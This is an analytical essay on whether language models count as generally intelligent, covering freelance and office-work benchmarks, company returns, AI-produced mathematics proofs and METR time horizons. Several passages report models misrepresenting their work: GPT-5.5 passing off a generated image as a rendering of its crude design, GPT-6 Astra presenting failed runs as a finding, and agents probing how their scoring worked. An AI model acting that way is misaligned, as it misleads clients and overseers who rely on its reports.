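One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how a judge could go wrong. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a floor plan. GPT-5.5 built a crude three-dimensional model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that was not based on that model. A judge has to open the design file to notice this, and the Center thinks AI judges fail because they are bad at operating the programs that open such files.

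This is some of the best evidence for the rebuttal's general case for distrusting scores. The newer models had improved faster at making work look finished than at finishing it, and an automated judge that was accurate for older models did not detect the difference. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which is what Hardt would expect of a benchmark whose absolute scores are wrong.

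### Epoch's attempts to automate its own jobs

A benchmark of freelance projects needs instructions that a stranger can follow, but much salaried work depends on knowing how an organisation likes things done. Epoch AI has twice tested models on such work, using its own staff's tasks.

Anson Ho, a researcher there, made the first attempt, which he described in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), published the same week as the essay. He spent between 30 and 60 minutes on each of three tasks, and the models failed all of them:

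- Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than forty adjustable settings. The site worked, but many of its predictions were wrong and some features were missing.
- Claude Opus 4.5 had to write an article from data that Ho supplied. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds, then decided that he would rather start again.
- ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, had to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's newsletter and website, which takes Ho about two hours. It copied the main text into the newsletter, but invented the footnotes.

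The footnote failure is the hardest to reconcile with an expert tier, because the task requires no expertise. Ho gave AI only a 5% to 10% chance of managing any particular one of the three tasks by the end of 2026, and estimated that the chance for each would reach 50% between late 2027 and early 2029.

Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in October 2026. It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results with a rubric listing what they would expect from a human colleague. The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

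The models met 65% of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. The requirements they met may have been the easy ones, so the figure does not mean that models can do 65% of the work. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

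A high average on a rubric can coexist with almost no acceptable work. Suppose a task has 20 requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. The chance of meeting all 20 is then that probability raised to the power of 20:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that misunderstands a task will miss several requirements at once, so real requirements are not independent and the true figures would be less extreme. But the pattern helps explain why scores on the Remote Labor Index stayed near zero for months and then rose quickly. A model can improve a great deal before most of its work becomes acceptable, and after that a small improvement makes a large difference to its score.

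Failed work can still be valuable. If a job takes a person ten hours, and she can check a model's failed draft in two and repair it in four, she saves four hours. But she has to know which parts are wrong, and the most serious error that Hong and colleagues describe was hard to see. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and allowed them too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do, and a reader who saw only the write-up might have believed it.

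This is close to what Quattrociocchi and colleagues mean by weak error correction, and it happened to one of the strongest models available in the autumn of 2026, within months of its excellent results in theoretical physics. The physics problems were well defined, whereas in Epoch's experiment the model had to detect on its own that something had gone wrong. Hong and colleagues similarly found that models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's charts and still produced one with too much information.

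A second round included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

This standard is demanding, though, because few educated adults could do all of these jobs well on their first day at Epoch, and the people who do them had time to learn. Epoch's choice of tasks also puts the models at a disadvantage in one respect. It removed a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. If evaluators keep removing tasks that models have mastered, tests of this kind will keep showing that models cannot do the job.

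AI agents also get mixed results on simple office chores. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests agents on requests from a small simulated company with customer records, emails and spreadsheets. The grader checks only the state of the company's data afterwards, not the agent's written reply. In Anthropic's November comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score, 53.9%.

### What companies report

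The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, a share that was flat. Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The rebuttal's statement that a minority of firms report meaningful returns therefore still holds, and these figures are better evidence for it than NANDA's.

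However, those figures are a poor guide to what the models can do. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold, partly because of better tools and budgets, but the share of companies that reported an effect on profit did not rise with it. Companies that already reported an effect may have gained more than before, but the 37% would not show this.

The lag has several ordinary causes. A company has to give a model access to its files, check that this is legal, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Price matters too, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify paying for Fable 5.2. Even when AI changes a market, the effect is hard to interpret. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related freelance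 projects had larger budgets and involved more work. That could mean that AI makes freelancers more valuable, or that clients need a lot of human help to get anything useful out of it.

### From economic effect to intelligence

Chen and colleagues are right that the definition of general intelligence does not require profitability. Many intelligent people earn little, and simple machines such as vending machines can be profitable.

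The rebuttal, however, uses profits as evidence, and something can be evidence without being part of a definition. Fever does not define influenza, but a patient without one is less likely to have it. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely modest returns would be if LLMs did have general intelligence. Suppose that modest returns would be 70% likely even then, because companies move slowly, and 90% likely if LLMs lacked it. By Bayes' rule, observing modest returns would be only weak evidence against general intelligence, lowering odds of 1 to 1 to about 0.78 to 1 (0.7/0.9).

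Defenders of LLMs often compare them with electricity to argue that a technology can be powerful even if its economic benefits come slowly. The economic historian Paul David showed in 1990 that factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work.

The comparison has a weakness that favours Marcus and colleagues, because an intelligent employee can adapt to an office in a way that a motor cannot adapt to a factory. Companies take on new people every week without redesigning their work, because a new colleague asks questions, learns from feedback and is usually useful within a few months. If a model were that flexible, companies would probably need less reorganisation to benefit from it. Managers complained to NANDA's researchers that the tools did not learn from feedback. If they are right, a limit in the technology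 would explain slow adoption, rather than companies' failure to use an ability the models already have.

Both explanations are probably true to some extent, and surveys of profits cannot separate them. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch's tests can do this better because their results don't depend on adoption. The testers give the model access, tools and a brief, then assess its work. In February 2026, such tests strongly supported the rebuttal for design and other practical work, but supported it much less for writing and research. By November they supported it only in part, since judges accepted about two in five of Fable 5.2's freelance projects.

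Even a perfect score on tests of separate tasks would not cover everything people are paid to do. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines here as matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He says this excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many. Ho expects something similar in his own job. If a model learns to prepare good questions for Epoch's podcast, he writes, the hard part will be understanding the guest's answers and asking good follow-up questions during the conversation.

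## Original mathematics and long independent tasks

Mathematics is a good place to test claims about originality because a proof is either valid or not, and a computer can check it line by line, without the human judgment needed to decide whether a client would accept a freelancer's bathroom design. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that LLMs have solved some open problems, but say the results mainly show that models can "rapidly search, recombine, and iterate over existing techniques", and they cite the mathematician Terence Tao in support. How the models reached these results is also relevant to the rebuttal's complaints about long tasks, lasting goals and human scaffolding.

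### The Erdős problems in early 2026

The open problems they mention come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists more than a thousand of Erdős's questions on a website. Some are famous conjectures, and others are remarks that hardly anyone followed up. A problem may be listed as open only because somebody looked for a published solution and did not find one.

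Many of the early AI successes consisted of finding solutions that had already been published. In October 2025, GPT-5 located published answers to ten supposedly open problems. Over the following months, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly through an improved kind of literature search, Scientific American reported. In other cases, LLMs combined existing theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two cases, an LLM found an original proof with little human help, according to a passage Human Progress quotes from the same article.

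One of the best-known cases is problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. Tao, a Fields medallist who started a public record of AI's contributions to the Erdős problems, wrote in January 2026 that AI had solved it "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on a first attempt. He saw a "genuine increase in capability", but said the result fitted earlier cases of AI "using existing methods". Few people had tried the intended problem, because Erdős had misstated it and mathematicians had only recently worked out what he meant. The solution also resembled a 2014 paper by Carl Pomerance, who then used that paper's methods to write his own short solution.

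Tao was more impressed by another proof from GPT-5.2 Pro, which he called "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, as The Decoder reported. He also warned that people publicise successes and rarely report failures. In a database of attempts on Erdős problems, one to two per cent succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. In a list of AI contributions, Tao noted that people did most of the work on the difficult research papers and used AI for secondary jobs such as code, calculations and pictures. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026), he describes models as "very good at scouring big lists of problems for low-hanging fruit".

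Tao's comments support the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that the models of early 2026 worked mainly with existing methods. Their further claim, that the models showed no "domain-general" strategies, goes beyond what he wrote about problem 728. They also had good grounds for saying that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure. Bloom, an expert on the list, agrees. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe many of the problems AI solved as forgotten questions that needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques.

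### From forgotten questions to famous conjectures

Within a few months, that description no longer fit the best results. In the spring of 2026 Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro the statement of a 60-year-old Erdős problem about sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that he supplied no other information. Earlier attempts had begun by restating the question in terms of probability. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the model solved it in its original form, apparently with a method new for problems of this kind.

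In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be one unit apart. Mathematicians had written many papers about it. Bloom thinks AI's solutions to this and two other famous problems marked "a watershed moment". A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture followed in July, and ten more major results followed in August.

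In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Timothy Gowers (2026), another Fields medallist, examined whether LLMs were especially good at finding counterexamples. He noted that almost all the most famous problems they had solved involved finding counterexamples, though they could also prove difficult theorems. A particular talent for counterexamples would have supported the rebuttal's case, because searching for an object with certain properties sounds less like reasoning than proving a general statement. Gowers also argued that LLMs could not yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, or their speed would have produced "much more of a flood of results".

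Eight weeks later, OpenAI released 372 results from most broad areas of mathematics. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined what the company had disclosed. OpenAI classed 63% of the problems as fully solved and a further 27% as solved in special cases. For 42%, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, were counterexamples. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9% of them. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the cost at between $100 and $1,000 per result.

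In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a later count across all of mathematics, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved within six months. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a full year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Problems that mathematicians discuss this often cannot have stayed open because they were obscure, so the rebuttal's point about obscurity no longer explains AI's successes.

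Tao, whom the rebuttal cited as an authority, had also changed his view by September. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration that he had signed with 24 other Fields medallists. They write that LLMs "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They also criticise AI companies, so they had little reason to exaggerate what the companies' models can do.

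### Whether "recombination" describes the proof of VP ≠ VNP

Counting solved problems does not show whether the solutions were original. One of the most important solutions, the proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, concerns two numbers calculated from a square table. To get the *determinant*, one takes an entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and multiplies them together. One does this in every possible way and adds up the products, giving half of them a minus sign. The *permanent* is the same sum without the minus signs. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, works through a table of the numbers 1 to 9 in order, whose determinant is 0 and whose permanent is 450.

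A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in roughly 20³, or 8,000, steps. The fastest known method for the permanent takes roughly 2²⁰, or a million, steps, and the gap widens quickly as tables grow.

In the late 1970s, Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. He considered calculations that only add and multiply but may reuse earlier results. Roughly, VP contains the formulas that such calculations can evaluate in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³, where *n* is the number of rows. VNP is a broader class, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. VP ≠ VNP therefore means that the permanent needs more steps than any fixed power of *n*. The statement is an algebraic analogue of the more famous P ≠ NP, which is still open.

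Anthropic released a proof on 23 November, and OpenAI released another later the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must be at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

where c is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. If c were 1, the power of *n* would be 2 for *n* = 2⁸, 3 for *n* = 2²⁷ and 10 for *n* = 2¹⁰⁰⁰. It keeps growing, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power.

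In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow outlines how Anthropic's proof works:

1. It adapts a tool of Volker Strassen's, the asymptotic spectrum, to split the problem into two cases.
2. A rank argument deals with one case. Such arguments measure how complicated something is by counting the independent rows of a matrix.
3. Diagonalization deals with the other. Georg Cantor used this technique in the nineteenth century to construct an object that differs from the first item on a list in one place, from the second item in another, and so on, so that it cannot be on the list.

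Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, thinks the two companies' proofs look similar. Both begin with a "highly nontrivial" kind of compression and end with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

These ingredients are decades old, so "recombination" describes the proof fairly well. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues contrast recombining existing techniques with "genuinely novel" strategies, and that contrast is hard to maintain here, because most of the problem was finding out which old tools would work and how to adapt them. Specialists already knew about rank and diagonalization but lacked a way to make them work on the permanent. Neither company's proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, an ambitious research programme that had tried to separate the permanent from the determinant with advanced algebraic geometry.

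Human mathematicians work in much the same way. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), which includes responses to the October results, Roman Sauer repeats the saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks, which they apply again and again. One of his own is to replace a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, a different branch of mathematics. He found this trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply creative". They recombine known ideas, but they also apply a technique in subjects where its inventor had not used it. This is close to the transfer that Marcus and colleagues say current systems lack.

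The best mathematicians may still have an ability that the models don't, such as inventing a whole new theory. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change of method that everyone had missed, and that experts take time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Aaronson gave his impression of the VP ≠ VNP proofs a day after their release, and said he understood little of them so far. In an earlier post, *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he predicted that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in the October papers could do all sorts of new things with them. Whether they do will be a better test of originality than first impressions.

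### How much of the work people did

Three days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, as Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and the hypothesis limits the error in a formula that estimates how many there are up to any point. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis guarantees that the best version of the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million.

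Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day using several proof-checking programs.

The proof was a joint effort. In Alpöge's account, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises it, he directed the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another where it seemed possible to combine two ideas. Claude's crucial suggestion came late in the argument. Quattrociocchi and colleagues could fairly cite this as a case of human scaffolding. In other cases, people contributed much less:

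| Result | Date in 2026 | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős problem 728 | January | Worked out what Erdős had meant and gave feedback on a first attempt |
| Price's Erdős problem | Spring | Entered the question as a single prompt |
| OpenAI's 372 results | October | Posed about 4,000 known problems |
| Faster method for minimum spanning trees | November | Checked, simplified and clarified the argument |
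| Riemann hypothesis | November | Guided the search |

Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that a single agent produced almost all of the October results from a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of these results, and a prompt can contain a useful hint. The spanning-tree result, which gives the fastest possible kind of method for finding the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, comes from three university researchers. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

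In every row of the table, people had already posed the question. Valiant had defined VP and VNP and explained why they mattered decades before any model worked on them. Human mathematicians also spend much of their time on other people's problems, and nobody thinks less of them for solving a famous conjecture that someone else proposed. But Adamczewski and Bloom point out that in much of research the harder part is finding the right question. They quote Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas, the intermediate results on the way to a theorem, is often much more difficult than proving them. A model that proves a major theorem from one prompt has to find its own lemmas, so it already does some of what Litt describes, but this doesn't show that it can decide which theorem is worth proving.

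Adamczewski and Bloom also tested models without any human guidance. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the Erdős list for their interest and difficulty. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300, up to 72 hours of working time and no internet access. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000.

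One of the five was the first problem on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931. It is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in a set of *n* such numbers the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for any fraction, however small, there is a set whose largest member is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

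Two out of 68 is a low score, but Bloom had looked for the hardest and most interesting open problems, and few mathematicians could solve even one. Between August and late 2026, people and AI systems together solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI (2026). The test is good evidence that original mathematics does not require human help. It also confirms Tao's point about failures, since someone who heard only about the five solutions would have greatly overestimated the model.

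### Tasks that take a person more than a day

Astra disproved Erdős's first conjecture in two of four attempts, which took 27 and 84 hours. An agent that lost track of its reasoning could hardly have done this. But the model's working time is a poor measure of a task's length, because a slow system can spend days on an easy task.

METR uses a better measure, the *time horizon*. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, so a model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, and usually more of the shorter ones.

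The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. (Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, but METR had changed the tasks.) If horizons grew at a steady rate between these two dates, the best was about six hours when the rebuttal appeared. Quattrociocchi and colleagues were therefore describing systems that failed at about half of the software tasks that would fill most of a working day. It was reasonable to say that those systems "struggle with long-horizon reasoning", but the description fits the models of late 2026 much less well.

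A success rate of 50% is far below what an employer expects, though. Suppose that the odds of success halve whenever a task's length doubles. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time, or at odds of four to one, on tasks a quarter as long, about seven hours. A 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to one, would limit it to tasks of about 16 minutes. The real relationship may be different, but a model with a long horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks, and reliability is one of the rebuttal's requirements.

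Software tasks also suit models because an agent can run its program, see an error message and try again. Someone who spends a week negotiating a contract gets much less feedback along the way. METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the 27-hour figure does not cover those tasks.

### Choosing the next experiment

Scientists have to decide what to try next, often with no clear sign of which idea will work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each participant, either a model or a human expert, designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so better programmers had no advantage.

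Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts they had recruited. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently in its experiments, needing roughly 43% as much to get equally far. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This result weakens the claim that models need people to evaluate and correct their work, because participants in TasteVal have to interpret disappointing results and change their approach. The fixed coding agent makes the comparison fair but also removes part of the job, and models were weak at turning ideas into workable experiments in Epoch AI's tests. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose the eight tasks, all in AI research, which developers have strong reasons to train their models on. TasteVal may also miss other kinds of scientific taste, such as knowing when to replace a problem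 with an easier one, which Chandra and colleagues thought agents did badly in physics.

### Goals of one's own

Chen and colleagues agree with much of the rebuttal on this point. In a passage that a reader quotes on Daily Nous, they grant that LLMs "do not form independent goals or initiate action unprompted", and that even coding agents typically act only when a user triggers a task. They add that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but not for intelligence, which is why they make the comparison with an oracle. The rebuttal requires autonomy for AGI, and no test of a model can settle which criterion is right.

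Will Conner, the reader who quotes the passage, thinks the essay dismisses the matter too quickly. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to "form new goals in response to novel situations" and pursue them adaptively. If so, he concludes, LLMs could not be generally intelligent even in principle.

His requirement can mean two things. The first is setting intermediate goals for a task that somebody else has assigned, which current models clearly do. In ARC-AGI-3 they have to discover what counts as winning before they can pursue it, and in a long proof they must choose which lemmas to attempt and when to give up on one. They sometimes adopt goals that nobody wanted, as when agents in an OpenAI evaluation tried to find out how the scoring worked. The comparison with an oracle is therefore outdated, which strengthens the essay's case.

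The other meaning is having aims of one's own that outlast any particular task. None of the mathematical results is evidence of that. Astra worked on Erdős's conjecture for 84 hours because Adamczewski and Bloom had told it to, and nothing suggests that it would have returned to the subject unprompted the next day. This is a shortfall by the definitions of Voss and of Goertzel and Pennachin, who wanted machines that direct themselves. It is harder to see as a lack of intelligence, since a brilliant engineer who thinks about engineering only when her employer assigns her work is no less intelligent for it.

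But self-direction, as the rebuttal describes it, is partly a cognitive ability, even by the essay's standards. Judging which questions deserve years of work takes knowledge and foresight, and Chen and colleagues list science among the domains in which a general intelligence must do well. Erdős, for example, was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. A model without desires could still show this judgement by giving good advice about what to study next. Tests like FrontierMath Erdős do not measure this judgement because they supply the questions.

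### From mathematics to other kinds of work

Inferring general ability from original mathematics is riskier for a model than for a person. Abilities tend to go together in people, so if a woman proved VP ≠ VNP, her colleagues would have good reason to expect her to manage most ordinary intellectual work too. GPT-6 Astra solved Erdős problems and nearly all of the unpublished physics questions, but in the same autumn it wrongly treated a set of empty answers as an important finding in one of Epoch's experiments.

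Mathematics with Lean suits these systems unusually well because a proof checker automates much of the evaluation that the rebuttal says people have to do. The checker rejects every faulty proof and shows where the fault lies, so a model can fail hundreds of times and submit only the attempt that passes. Developers can also train models on an almost unlimited supply of such problems. No existing program can check a legal strategy or a magazine article this way.

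A checker cannot supply ideas, though, and there are far too many possible proofs to rely on trial and error alone. The October results also came from most areas of mathematics, which use very different methods. The proofs are therefore strong evidence of flexible reasoning wherever a problem has a precise statement and a firm test of success. They support Chen and colleagues' case very well for mathematics and much of science, but are weaker evidence for practical reasoning and creative work, which Chen and colleagues also place in the expert tier.

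Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote before any of these proofs. They could drop their remarks about Erdős problems and keep their complaints about reliability and judgement in less well-defined work. For example, Lean accepted all 17 million lines of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no such checker exists for an explanation written for human readers. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at such an explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop".
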